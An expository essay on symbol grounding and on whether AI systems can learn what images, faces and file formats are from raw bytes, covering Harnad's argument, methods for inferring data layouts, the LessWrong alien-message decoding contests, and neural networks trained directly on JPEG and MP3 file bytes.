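# Can an AI system learn from raw data what a human, a face or a file format is? What grounding requires

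## What the question asks and what grounding can mean

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, grounding is the connection that makes a symbol, or an internal state of a system, refer to something in the world. The word "cat" refers to cats when it is used by a person who can recognise them, pick them up and talk about them. A computer program can also print "cat", and philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over what else the program would need for the word to refer to cats.

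The question can also be asked about a system that starts without words. Machine-learning systems take in numbers, which people normally arrange beforehand. Suppose instead that a system received only the bytes of many files, or only a camera's readings, with no description of what they represent. Could it learn that some of the bytes follow the rules of JPEG, a common format for photographs, that those bytes hold pictures, and that some of the pictures show people?

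### What a learner receives

Here are twelve bytes, each a whole number between 0 and 255:

10, 240, 10, 10, 10, 240, 10, 10, 10, 240, 10, 10

If the bytes are read as brightness values, four to a row, they make a picture three rows high of a bright vertical bar on a dark ground. With three to a row, the bright values become scattered dots. Many colour pictures store three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Read that way, the same bytes give four pixels: one green, one blue, one nearly black and one red. They could equally be sound, with a click on every fourth sample. The bytes contain no record of the picture's width or number of colour channels, or even of whether they are a picture. Someone who chooses the first reading still cannot tell whether the bar shows a post, a lit doorway or the numeral 1.

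The values in the row repeat every four places. Neighbouring rows of a picture tend to resemble each other, so this repetition is some evidence for a width of four. Any progress a learner makes with such data will come from regularities like this one.

A raw stream is a sequence of numbers that reaches a learner without any description. An encoding is a rule that turns content, such as a picture, into a sequence of bytes, and a file format is a published encoding. The toy picture above is encoded as one byte per spot. JPEG compresses pictures, so a byte in a JPEG file doesn't correspond to a spot in the scene.

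*Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) says that, for a computer, a digital image is a two-dimensional array of numbers that means nothing beyond colours and illumination. A raw stream gives a computer even less to work with, because somebody has to decode the file and supply the width before there is a two-dimensional array of colours.

### Learning by prediction

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. One way to train it is to have it predict what comes next. Given the first five bytes of the row above, it outputs a probability for each of the 256 values that the sixth byte could take. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true value, here 240. If the network gives every value the same probability, the penalty is −log₂(1/256), or 8 bits. The training procedure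 works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the penalty, makes those changes, and goes on to the next example. If the network later gives 240 a probability of one half, the penalty falls to 1 bit. The parameters then carry some trace of the period of four, although nobody supplied the width of the picture.

Large language models learn from text in the same way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the steps. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and estimates the probability of every possible next token. The training algorithm then compares these estimates with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

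This is self-supervised learning, training on a task made from the data itself, with no human labels. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, a 2025 survey, calls this a "pretext task", the standard name. Predicting the next item is only one such task. The network may instead have to fill in a hidden part of an image or identify which transformation was applied to the image. Contrastive methods, another large family, train a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images.

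A trained network's representation of an input is the set of internal numbers it computes from that input. A feature is a direction or a single unit in the representation that responds to one kind of thing, such as faces. The word "concept" is best kept for a feature, or group of features, that identifies a kind of thing across varied inputs and also contributes to further prediction or action.

To see what a representation contains, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the network's parameters and train a very simple classifier on its internal numbers, with labels such as "face" and "no face". According to *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026), researchers keep the classifier simple because its success should then depend on the structure of the representation and very little on the classifier's own power. That study also probes a frozen network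 with random parameters, which is a useful control because untrained models sometimes do well. The experimenter supplies the labels, so a successful probe shows that a person who already has the category "face" can read it out of the network. It does not show whether the network uses that category in its own computation.

### What people put in

Many hypotheses fit the twelve bytes, so a learner needs some inductive bias to favour the vertical bar over the coloured squares. An inductive bias is an assumption that favours some hypotheses over others, built into a learner through its architecture, its objective or the preparation of its data. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small filter at every position of the picture. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears, and it requires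 someone to have specified which pixels are neighbours.

Scaffolding is human knowledge supplied to the learner from outside, most visibly as labels. Li and Krishna describe how their team built ImageNet, the dataset behind much of modern object recognition. The team collected fifteen million images from the internet, took 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and between 2007 and 2009 hired about fifty thousand people in 167 countries to label the images and check the labels.

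Training without labels still depends on many human choices. Lao (2026) points out in *Position* that web images already reflect the people who took and chose them. An image search for "tiger" returns mostly centred animals in standard poses, and cups in images tend to have their handles on the right. Training objectives also contain assumptions. Contrastive training often treats a mirrored copy of an image as equivalent to the original, which is harmless for cats, but flipping a road sign can reverse its meaning. In Lao's plots for the DINO family of self-supervised vision models, accuracy on ImageNet rises with more object-centred training data and drops when the additional images are more generic. Lao takes the drop as a sign that the objective depends on each picture having a single dominant object. However, ImageNet itself consists of such pictures, so some of the drop may come from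 the choice of test.

Every learning system involves human choices, since somebody has to build the sensor and pick the objective, so one could object that "with less help" has no clear meaning. Lao agrees that such choices are always present and sees this as a reason to state the assumptions openly. Which assumptions they are matters a great deal to the question of what a system could discover. Nearby pixels tend to belong to the same surface in images from almost any camera, whereas the interesting thing sits in the middle of the frame because a photographer put it there. Lao allows for this kind of difference, counting geometry, motion and physical interaction as sources of useful assumptions that do not reduce to human bias.

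### Harnad's dictionary

Even if a network extracts structure from its numbers, an old argument holds that structure alone is not enough. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad directed this argument at symbolic AI in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Symbolic AI programs manipulate tokens by explicit rules that respond only to the tokens' shapes. A person can read the tokens as being about horses or chess. Harnad asked how that interpretation could belong to the system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

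Harnad's example is a person who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads from one string of unknown characters to more unknown characters. If the person already speaks another language, Harnad considers the task difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something very similar using a first language and their experience of the world. He thinks the task is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because the search would never reach what anything means. A later formal treatment, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), represents a dictionary as a graph of words and likewise concludes that at least some words must get their meaning from outside, because the definitions contain circles. It then looks for a small set of words from which a reader could learn all the others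 through definitions alone.

Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses, starting with "iconic" representations, which are internal copies of the shape an object projects onto the retina. These let a system discriminate, or judge how alike two inputs are. Images of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another, so identifying a horse also requires "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. The names of these categories can then be combined to ground new symbols. Someone who can identify horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra on first seeing one.

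Harnad proposed that neural networks could find the categorical features by learning from images paired with feedback about the correct names. His solution therefore includes labels, and it starts from input whose spatial shape is intact. A learner that gets a raw camera stream has one advantage over the dictionary reader. Light from the horse caused the numbers in the stream, and similar horses cause similar numbers, whereas the words "horse" and "mare" look nothing alike. But the learner must first recover the spatial shape that Harnad's system is given.

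Researchers still disagree about whether the grounding problem applies to modern networks. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, the link between words and what the senses perceive and the body does. Coelho Mollo and Millière find five different uses of "grounding" in the literature and object that this kind of link only connects one internal representation to another. They think the grounding that matters is reference, the relation between a representation and what it stands for in the world.

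### Five things that knowing a face can mean

Someone who says that a network "knows what a face is" may be claiming any of the following.

1. It predicts the data. Given half of a portrait, it fills in a plausible other half.
2. It has a feature that responds to faces, across poses and lighting, and to little else.
3. It links that feature to the word "face".
4. It uses the feature in action, as when a robot turns towards the person who is speaking.
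5. Some state inside it refers to faces, the ones out in the world.

Evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the next. For example, a network can predict pixels fairly well by relying on the similar brightness of neighbouring pixels, without learning anything specific to faces. Lao cites work by Balestriero and LeCun in which training by reconstruction favoured features that were poor for perception.

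A system that has learned a feature for faces has not thereby learned the word "face". English speakers use that word by convention, and no number of unlabelled photographs contains the convention. A system can also learn the word without the feature, as language models that have processed only text can write sensibly about faces. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that models with access to an image often answer questions about it without using it. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of perception unless the experimenter has checked that changing the picture changes the answer. Harnad also cautioned that a system that reliably produces "horse" in front of horses has only "an inert taxonomy" until it can combine the name with others into a statement such as "this is a horse".

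The gap between words and action appears in robots. Xie and Alanwar tested a policy, the network that chooses a robot's movements, in two kinds of scene. The policy completed the instructed task on 98% of trials when only the verbal instruction identified the task. When the layout of the scene also identified the task and the experimenters swapped the instruction for a different one, the policy never completed the newly instructed task. The same network had learned from both kinds of scene, so it could process the instructions, but they did not control what the robot did in scenes where they had been redundant during training. A second family of policies followed the swapped instruction on 28% of the same episodes, so the size of the effect depends on how developers train the system.

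Reference is harder to test. If a phone's face detector unlocks it for a good printed photograph as well as for its owner, the detector's state may always have been about a pattern of light that the owner's face usually causes, rather than about the face itself. Harnad remarked that an internal image no more means its object than the image in a camera does. He nonetheless proposed a largely behavioural standard, under which the interpretation of a properly symbolic system's symbols is fixed if the system can discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that some models trained only on text may have it. If they are right, a system could reach the last item on the list without the fourth. The choice between these positions depends on theories of what makes a state be about something,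 and behaviour alone may not decide it.

### What current models had help with

Current multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can tell that a photograph shows a person, and they handle common file types well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that reads detailed images and PDFs. The skill is uneven: that model's predecessor scored 100% on identification but 63.5% on counting in the vision tests on *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a page by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools. This is still enough to show that a machine can learn to recognise things in pictures.

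The ability of current models to recognize humans, faces and file formats is weak evidence about what a system can learn from a raw stream, because their training data included so many descriptions and explanations. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than a billion images, including images of people, as well as datasets that pair images with text, and web pages with their captions and alt text, the short descriptions that people attach to pictures. It also lists source code and technical documentation, the kind of writing in which people explain file formats. Google DeepMind captioned the audio and video used to train its video model, *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), at several levels of detail. Also, when a user uploads a photograph, ordinary software usually decodes the file before the network receives anything.

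Some of this help is unnecessary. Xie and Alanwar report that visual representations learned without language now match those learned with language supervision. But those networks were still given decoded images, with the width and colour channels already set. It is not yet known how much more of the help could be removed, and which of the five achievements would be lost with it.

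## Working out the format of an unknown file

A learner that received files with no software to decode them would have to work out the format first. People sometimes do this by hand, for instance with saved games when the game's makers never published the format. They look first for repetition, which shows the length of a record (a group of bytes that recurs with the same layout). In a picture, repetition also shows the number of channels and the width of a row.

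### Finding the row width

Take these twelve bytes:

10 50 90 50 12 52 91 49 11 54 88 51

To test whether they repeat every k places, compare each byte with the one k places later and average the absolute differences. The distance k is the lag. At lag 1 the first comparison is between 10 and 50, a difference of 40, and all eleven comparisons average 39.2. Lag 2 gives 40.7 and lag 3 gives 39.0. At lag 4 the average drops to 1.75, and with four bytes to a row the columns line up:

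10 50 90 50
12 52 91 49
11 54 88 51

Lag 8 scores almost as well, at 2.0, because a row also resembles the row two below it. A program therefore has to choose the shortest lag that scores well, or it may report twice the true width.

The calculation finds a period, but calling that period a row width is a further assumption, since four instruments read in turn could produce the same bytes. A longer file usually provides more evidence. In an uncompressed colour photograph with three bytes per pixel, a byte resembles the byte three places later, because both record the same colour at neighbouring spots. Lags of 6 and 9 also score well, though the match weakens with distance. It improves sharply when the lag reaches a full row, because each byte is then compared with the byte for the spot directly below. The short period gives the number of channels, and the long period divided by the short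 one gives the width in pixels.

### The LessWrong debate

In 2022, users of LessWrong, an online forum where AI is often discussed, argued about how far this kind of inference could go. They started from an old claim that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from a few video frames of a falling apple, but soon turned to the more basic question of whether anyone could decode an image file without being told what it was.

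One participant thought a patient programmer could work out the format of an unknown file. Suppose a file of 1,572,864 bytes nearly repeats every 3 bytes, and again every 1,024 triplets. The programmer would guess a grid of 1,024 by 512 cells with three values in each. The three values are correlated, so they probably measure similar things. The programmer would then look for short programs that generate something like the grid. The participant argued that a ray tracer is one of the first million ideas worth trying. A ray tracer follows straight lines from a viewpoint through each cell of a grid until they hit simple shapes in a three-dimensional space. A red sphere, a green plane, a blue plane and a bright sphere would be a fair approximation of an apple above a lawn on a sunny day. Adjusting these shapes would keep improving the match long after adjustments to a flat painting had stopped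 helping, which would be evidence that the data came from a three-dimensional scene.

Critics answered that these guesses come naturally only to someone who already knows about cameras and space. One critic calculated that if every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, the search would cover only programs of up to about 45 bytes, while a very compact ray tracer takes about 64. Defenders replied that a sensible search would start with simple geometric ideas about what a grid could be, rather than arbitrary strings of bytes. This shrinks the search enormously, but it relies on an inductive bias towards geometry, which the learner has to get from somewhere.

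The most persistent opponent gave a different example: a megabyte of telemetry, in which a machine sends back readings in fixed frames of, say, 20 bytes. If the first four bytes change little from one frame to the next, a program can shrink the file by storing only the changes. This does not show whether those bytes hold a whole number, a number with a fractional part, or the readings of two redundant thermometers. Even someone who guesses correctly may need the table that converts the sensor's counts into degrees, which is not in the file. The opponent argued that more data of the same kind would not help because too many hypotheses would still fit. Engineers usually solve this problem by experiment. They enter a known date into the program that writes the files and see which bytes change.

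The opponent is right about units and calibration, since a list of pressures contains the same bytes whether they are in kilopascals or pounds per square inch. The type of number is easier to infer than the example suggests, because different types leave different patterns in the bits. Research on unknown network protocols makes a similar separation. *SEMPRE* (2026) first looks for where each field of a message begins and ends, then gives each field a label from a fixed list written by people. The list contains types, such as integer or string, functions, such as length or checksum, and "unknown" for the rest.

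### Counting the possibilities

The same opponent argued that the search would be too large in any case. Suppose that each pixel takes 64 bits and nobody knows how the channels divide them. Making three channels means placing two boundaries in the 63 gaps between bits, which allows 63 × 62 / 2 = 1,953 arrangements. Four channels allow 39,711 and five allow 595,665. If the number of channels is also unknown, there are 2⁶³ arrangements, about nine quintillion. The decoder would also have to consider pixels of 63 bits, 62 bits and so on, and try each layout with every possible picture width and every possible length of the header, the descriptive bytes at the front of many files.

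This count matters only if a decoder must guess the whole format before it can score any part of it. Defenders pointed out that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a program can score the widths one at a time. In a typical brightness value, the leading bits seldom change between neighbouring pixels, while the last bits change almost at random. A boundary between channels therefore tends to appear where a bit that changes often is followed by one that rarely does, and a program can check each of the 63 gaps between bits separately. The header doesn't multiply the work either, because the program compares bytes a fixed lag apart, and 54 extra bytes at the front don't change which lag is best.

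The opponent's example was a picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels at three bytes each, or 2,764,800 bytes. A naive program that tries every lag compares each byte with every later byte. This takes about 3.8 trillion comparisons, or a little over an hour at a billion per second.

A much faster method uses squared differences instead of absolute ones. Since (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, and running totals give the sums of the squares, the only slow part is summing the products ab at each lag. That sum is the autocorrelation. A Fourier transform rewrites the data as a sum of waves. Squaring the size of each wave and transforming back gives the autocorrelation at all lags at once. A fast Fourier transform of n values takes roughly n log₂ n steps. With the file padded with zeros to 2²³ values, so that its end isn't compared with its beginning, the two transforms take about 390 million steps, some ten thousand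 times fewer than the naive search.

The combinatorial objection therefore fails for uncompressed pictures. The opponent also correctly pointed out that a picture and its mirror image get the same score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. A more serious problem is that most pictures on the internet are compressed, and compression removes the repetition that lags detect. Decoding such a file requires guessing a decompression procedure. If one step is wrong, the output will often be garbage, so the score gives little indication that the other steps were right. The optimistic participant thought that a sequence of PNG images, which are compressed without loss, would be manageable, and that H.264 video might be harder than all the other steps combined. The same participant later admitted not knowing whether the method would work on JPEGs.

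### Description length

Average differences suit pictures. A more general score is description length, the number of bits needed to state a proposed structure and then the data with its help. Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, write it as

L(M, X) = K(M) + K(X | M)

Let X be the data and M the proposed structure. K(M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs M, and K(X | M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs X when given M. The best structure has the smallest sum K(M) + K(X | M). Including K(M) penalises a structure that fits the data only because it contains so much detail.

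In the example above, the twelve bytes take 96 bits uncompressed. If the width is four, the first row takes 32 bits and each later byte is a correction between −3 and +4 to the byte above it. Each correction needs 3 bits, so the total is 32 + 8 × 3 = 56. Corrections to the preceding byte (lag 1) run from −42 to +43 and need 7 bits each, so the total is 8 + 11 × 7 = 85. Stating the rule takes extra bits, which would probably cancel the saving on twelve bytes but hardly matter for a file of two megabytes.

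No program can compute K exactly for every input, so researchers use estimates. They often test these on the Arecibo message, 1,679 bits that a radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent into space in 1974 as a picture of 73 rows and 23 columns. Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, arranged the bits at many different widths and found that estimated complexity dipped at a width of 23. Their main estimator cuts the picture into small blocks and looks up each block in a table compiled by running very many tiny programs. A block that such programs output often counts as simple. The method needs a message with some order in it, since no arrangement of random bits is likely to look simple. *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024) gives conditions under which the arrangement of lowest complexity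 indicates the original one. The conditions concern messages of growing length, and Zenil and Uthamacumaran do not show that they hold for any of the finite records they study.

Their analysis of the Arecibo message also shows how much the result depends on the estimator. A width of 11 ranked first on the raw score. The true width, 23, ranked first only after they corrected for the effect of the array's shape on the score. They examined that correction after an exploratory scan of the message, whose answer they already knew. When they compared each width with shuffled copies of the message, 23 stood out clearly, with further peaks at its multiples, for the same reason that lag 8, discussed above, did well. Noise quickly made the result less reliable. The true width still ranked first in 54% of trials with 3% of the bits inverted, and in 18% with 10% inverted.

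Description length alone is an awkward measure of how much there is to understand in data, because random noise has the longest description. *Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) instead finds the shortest description and counts only its structured part. Noise scores close to zero because almost all of its description consists of unstructured corrections. Uniform data also score low, because their whole description is short. Speech, text and photographs score high, and the method finds the correct shape for the Arecibo message. Mahon has not proved that only meaningful data score high, and doubts that a proof is possible without a formal account of what a readable message is.

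### The Alien Message contests

The LessWrong debate led to several practical tests. The first was the Alien Message contest, in which the organiser posted a 16,760-byte file and gave participants two weeks to work together to find the process that had generated it.

Participants noticed that a bit matched the bit 64 places earlier 68% of the time, against 55% for the bit immediately before it. One participant then tried reading each group of 64 bits as a double-precision floating-point number, the usual format for storing numbers with fractional parts. All 2,095 values fell between −4 and 4.2, and the first eight had at most three decimal places. They were 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The fourth is half of the first, and the fifth is half of the second. The last three are the product of −0.5 and 0.65 plus one, the difference between those two numbers, and that difference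 with its sign reversed. The program that generated the file repeatedly looked at the next two numbers in its own output. If either was above 2 or below −2, it took only the first and added half of it to the end. Otherwise it took both and added three new numbers, calculated in the same way as the last three above.

After two days, a participant posted the full solution, a program of fewer than twenty lines whose output matched the file exactly. An ordinary zip program had only reduced the file to 59% of its size. In this case, finding a short description of the file was the same as understanding it, because the program was the process that had produced the data.

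Several participants complained that the encoding was trivial. Any programmer's computer uses double-precision numbers, so the solvers could recognise the format and did not have to deduce which bits held the sign, the size and the fraction. The organiser regretted the choice and said the next contest should use something more alien. Because the format was familiar, the result shows less about a learner with no knowledge of formats, although the solvers did find the arithmetic rule from the numbers alone.

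The opponent from the debate then set a harder test, *Eavesdropping on Aliens*, with a file of about two megabytes. The opponent had started from a picture and given every pixel a 24-bit value with some random noise. Each pixel measured only one colour because of a Bayer filter, the mosaic of colour filters found in many cameras. The transmission used groups of seven bits, with the seventh a parity bit for detecting errors. In the debate, the opponent had said that raw files from cameras with such filters were close to impossible to decode without access to the camera or its software.

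A solver posting as Mateon1 opened the data in an image editor, tried different layouts, and within about an hour and a half recognised a crystal of the metal bismuth. Mateon1 already knew what bismuth looks like, and recognised it while still having the encoding partly wrong. By the next morning Mateon1 had worked out the parity bits, the filter pattern and the formula for the noise. The setter had expected solvers to need the transmission format before they could see anything, and conceded that little difficulty remained once someone had made out the picture. The strongest example from the debate, a file of telemetry, was not tested. The setter had prepared one but decided against using it because anything other than an image seemed unapproachable.

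The bismuth file also tested a prediction about compression. The optimistic participant had held that predicting data well and understanding them are usually the same thing. On that view, the best compressor for a picture of a scene should contain a model of the scene and a way to render it, plus a table of corrections. These are the sizes that Mateon1 reported:

| Version of the file | Bytes |
|---|---|
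| Original | 2,100,086 |
| Compressed with zpaq, a general-purpose program | 846,149 |
| Compressed with cmix, a stronger general-purpose program | 760,584 |
| Compressed with knowledge of the format, without headers | 712,439 |
| The random noise alone, at its theoretical minimum | 465,255 |

Full knowledge of the format made the file only 6% smaller than cmix had made it. Most of what remained was noise, and subtracting it from both sizes raises the saving to 16%. Mateon1 said that the decompressor would contain useful information about the file format but no useful representation of the bismuth. Mateon1 thought a model of the crystal might save more space than it took up with dozens or hundreds of photographs from different angles, but not with one. The smaller file was therefore some evidence that the solver understood the encoding, but no evidence of a model of the object. The optimist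 had already allowed for one kind of exception, in which someone may know exactly how a scrambled sequence was made, apart from one secret number, and still be unable to predict any of it.

The first contest's organiser also posted a sequel, *Challenge*. Its file was generated by a program about as long as the first one, built from integer arithmetic. The organiser wrote that they would be "shocked" if anyone solved it, and by May 2024 nobody had posted a solution. Fewer people may have tried, since the sequel came soon after the first contest. The organiser thought the first file was easy because every number in it depended simply on two earlier ones, so solvers could confirm a guess about a few numbers without knowing the rest.

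A sender who wants to be understood can provide many such clues. The Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016) lists 66 individuals and teams who correctly decoded a puzzle message, written to be read, in less than six weeks. *A Sign in Space*, an art project in which a European spacecraft at Mars transmitted a simulated alien signal, proved much harder. A radio astronomer who helped to receive it said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Could You Decode a Message From Aliens?* that without the file's format "you pretty much can do nothing". According to Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded Alien Signal From Mars*, the two solvers needed a year to find a picture of five amino acids, in which clusters of one, six, seven and eight pixels stood for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. Those are the elements' atomic numbers, so reading the picture also took some chemistry. ESA's *To Mars and Back*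 explains that the message's intended meaning was still unresolved even then.

### Encrypted data

None of these methods work on an encrypted file. A good cipher turns a file into bytes that nobody without the key can tell apart from random ones. Two random bytes differ by 85.3 on average, so every lag gets about that score and no width stands out. General-purpose compressors cannot shrink the file either.

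The optimist in the debate conceded this and gave the example of about a million zeros encrypted with the standard cipher AES-256 under a passphrase of twenty hexadecimal digits. In a mode of the cipher that hides repetition, the result looks like noise, yet it has a very short description, consisting of the number of zeros, the cipher and the passphrase. That description is hard to find because there are 2⁸⁰ possible passphrases. Trying them all at a trillion guesses per second would take about 38,000 years, even if the searcher already knew which cipher to use and what to look for. A passphrase with one wrong digit also produces noise, so the searcher can't tell when a guess is close.

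The compressed data inside a JPEG file also look irregular at most lags. But the JPEG rules contain no secret, and every JPEG file follows them, so a learner with many files has evidence that no single file could provide.

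## Neural networks trained on the bytes of files

Since 2023, several research groups have trained neural networks on the bytes of media files without decoding them first. JPEG is the most common test format. A network that reads JPEG bytes has to handle every transformation the encoder applied to the picture.

### From picture to JPEG file

The encoder first converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one value for brightness and two for colour. People see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness, so the encoder usually stores the two colour channels at a lower resolution. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.

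The next step, the discrete cosine transform, rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a flat square to a fine checkerboard. Let f(x, y) be the value in column x and row y of the block, minus 128, with x and y running from 0 to 7. The weight of pattern (u, v) is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C(u) = 1 for any other u. If every value in a block is 138, f is 10 everywhere, and the flat pattern has a weight of ¼ × ½ × 640 = 80. The other 63 weights are zero.

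The next step, quantisation, loses most of the detail. The encoder divides each weight by a number from a table and rounds the result. Suppose a block has a weight of 80 for the flat pattern, −31 for the pattern changing slowly from left to right, and 4 for the one changing slowly from top to bottom. A typical table has 16, 11 and 12 for those patterns, so the encoder keeps 5, −3 and 0. The quality setting in photo software controls this table, and lower quality means larger divisors and more zeros.

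The encoder lists the 64 results from the coarsest pattern to the finest. Run-length coding replaces each run of zeros with a count, and a single end-of-block symbol stands for all the zeros at the end. Huffman coding then turns each symbol into a string of bits, with the shortest strings for the most common symbols.

Those strings have different lengths, and the encoder packs them together without gaps. In a toy code where A is 0, B is 10 and C is 11, the sequence BCA becomes 10110. Eight copies of BCA fill exactly five bytes, whose values are 181, 173, 107, 90 and 214. The bytes all differ, even though the symbols repeat, because each copy starts at a different position within a byte. Adding an A at the front shifts every bit by one place, and the first five bytes become 90, 214, 181, 173 and 107.

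A byte with the value 181 always represents the same brightness in an uncompressed picture, but it has no fixed meaning in the compressed part of a JPEG file. To interpret it, a reader needs to know where in the byte a symbol begins, which depends on the lengths of all the symbols before it. The header is easier to learn because it stores the quantisation and Huffman tables uncompressed and in much the same place in every file.

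### ByteFormer

Horton, Mehta and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to classify images without decoding the files first. In *Bytes Are All You Need*, they trained a network called ByteFormer to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories from the bytes of their files. They saved the same labelled photographs in several formats and trained a separate network on each.

| Format | Bytes per picture | Correct category |
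|---|---|---|
| Pixel values with no header | 150,528 | 77.1% |
| TIFF, uncompressed | 150,668 | 77.3% |
| PNG, without its optional compression | 150,864 | 74.9% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 48,564 | 65.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 8,436 | 62.5% |

The researchers' own version of a standard vision network of similar size scored 74.4% on decoded pixels. The byte network probably did better on uncompressed files because it processed much longer sequences and so did more computation per picture.

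ByteFormer first converts each byte value into a vector learned in training. On TIFF files, nearby values, such as 100 and 101, ended up with related vectors. The vectors reflected the fact that a small change in a byte is a small change in the picture, though nobody had built this into the network. The pattern did not appear on JPEG files, as one would expect after Huffman coding.

The network could still have been counting how often each byte value occurs and ignoring the order. To test this, Horton and colleagues rearranged the bytes of JPEG files during both training and testing. The version of the network used in this test scored 60.8% on normal files. Accuracy fell to 3.1% when each file's bytes were put in a new random order, still well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Reversing the whole file made no difference, since neighbouring bytes stayed next to each other. Most of the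 useful information was therefore in the local arrangement of the bytes.

ByteFormer learned from heavily prepared data. During training, software decoded every picture, cropped and altered it in the usual ways, and saved it again, so only the finished network worked without a decoder. All the pictures were 224 pixels wide and high, so the row width never varied. The categories came from ImageNet's labels. But the network's design contains almost nothing specific to pictures. A single network trained on both TIFF photographs and uncompressed recordings of spoken words correctly classified 76.6% of the photographs and 90.1% of the words, with no indication of which kind of file it had received.

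### Predicting the next byte of a JPEG file

In *Compressed-Language Models for Understanding Compressed File Formats*, Pérez, Pardo and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model of standard design to predict the next byte of JPEG files. The pictures came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten categories. They saved each 32-by-32-pixel picture at one of nine quality settings.

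Each training sequence also contained two labels, a token for the JPEG quality and a token for the category, such as the digit 3. In some sequences these tokens came before the file, so that the network could learn to produce a file with a given quality and category. In others, a placeholder replaced them at the front, and the network had to predict them after reading the last byte.

The trained network recognised the quality setting with 100% accuracy on both collections. It named the digit correctly for 97.1% of MNIST files, but the category for only 56.9% of CIFAR files, where guessing would give 10%. Further training on the category token alone raised accuracy to over 99% on MNIST and over 74% on CIFAR. The low initial CIFAR score is partly due to the training objective, which covered hundreds of bytes but only two label tokens. Training on CIFAR had also not converged after 72 hours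 on one graphics processor.

The network could have achieved its perfect score for quality by using only the quantisation tables in the header, without learning anything about the compressed picture. The quality setting determines those tables, and ImageMagick, the program that Pérez and colleagues used to check the quality of generated files, reads the setting from them.

The next experiment tested whether the network could be used to detect and repair damage. The researchers took ten files from each collection and changed one byte at a time to each of the 255 other possible values. The network almost always gave the original file a higher probability than the damaged one. To locate the change, the researchers picked the byte with the lowest predicted probability given the bytes before it. This was the changed byte in 84.4% of cases for MNIST and 80.2% for CIFAR. To repair a byte whose position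 they already knew, they replaced it with the value the network rated most probable. This restored the original in 76.1% of cases for MNIST and 77.7% for CIFAR, and in every case where the change had made the file unreadable.

The network repairs a damaged byte using only the bytes before it, which are intact, so the overall repair score is the proportion of bytes in those ten files that it predicts correctly at the first attempt. Much of a tiny JPEG file is easy to predict because the header barely changes between files of the same quality. In the usual layout, the header of a colour image takes up about 620 bytes, and the whole file is often under a thousand. The header probably accounts for a large part of the 77.7%, but Pérez and colleagues do not give separate scores for the header and the compressed data.

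The files that the network wrote itself are better evidence. The researchers requested one for each combination of ten categories and nine quality settings, 90 per collection. A standard image library opened 99% of the MNIST files and 97% of the CIFAR files without an error or warning, and all of these had the requested quality. This test is lenient, since the library also accepted more than 80% of the files with one wrong byte. But almost all the MNIST files decoded to a clean picture of the requested digit, which a network that had memorised only headers could not have produced. One of the failures shows how the format spreads an error. More than half of the file's blocks decoded correctly, but the rest of the picture broke up into checkerboards and shifts of colour. The CIFAR results were weaker, with little variety within several categories.

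The labels contained no information about Huffman codes or the order of blocks, so the network must have learned those regularities from the bytes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that next-byte prediction can learn much of a compressed format, at least for very small pictures. Because the labels did indicate which files belonged to the same category, it does not show that a network would separate birds from lorries without them. One could test this by training a network on the bytes alone and then applying a linear probe.

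### Later byte models

MP3 compresses sound roughly as JPEG compresses pictures. ByteFormer had classified spoken words less accurately from MP3 files (89.2%) than from uncompressed audio (95.8%). When an encoder saves the same recording at 20 and at 32 kilobits per second, about 90% of the bytes differ, although a listener would hardly notice. An MP3 file consists of frames, each holding about 35 milliseconds of sound and beginning with a recognisable marker. *Transformers from Compressed Representations* (Leon Alcazar, Soldan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes the task easier by splitting the file into these frames. The system summarises each frame separately and then classifies the sequence of summaries.

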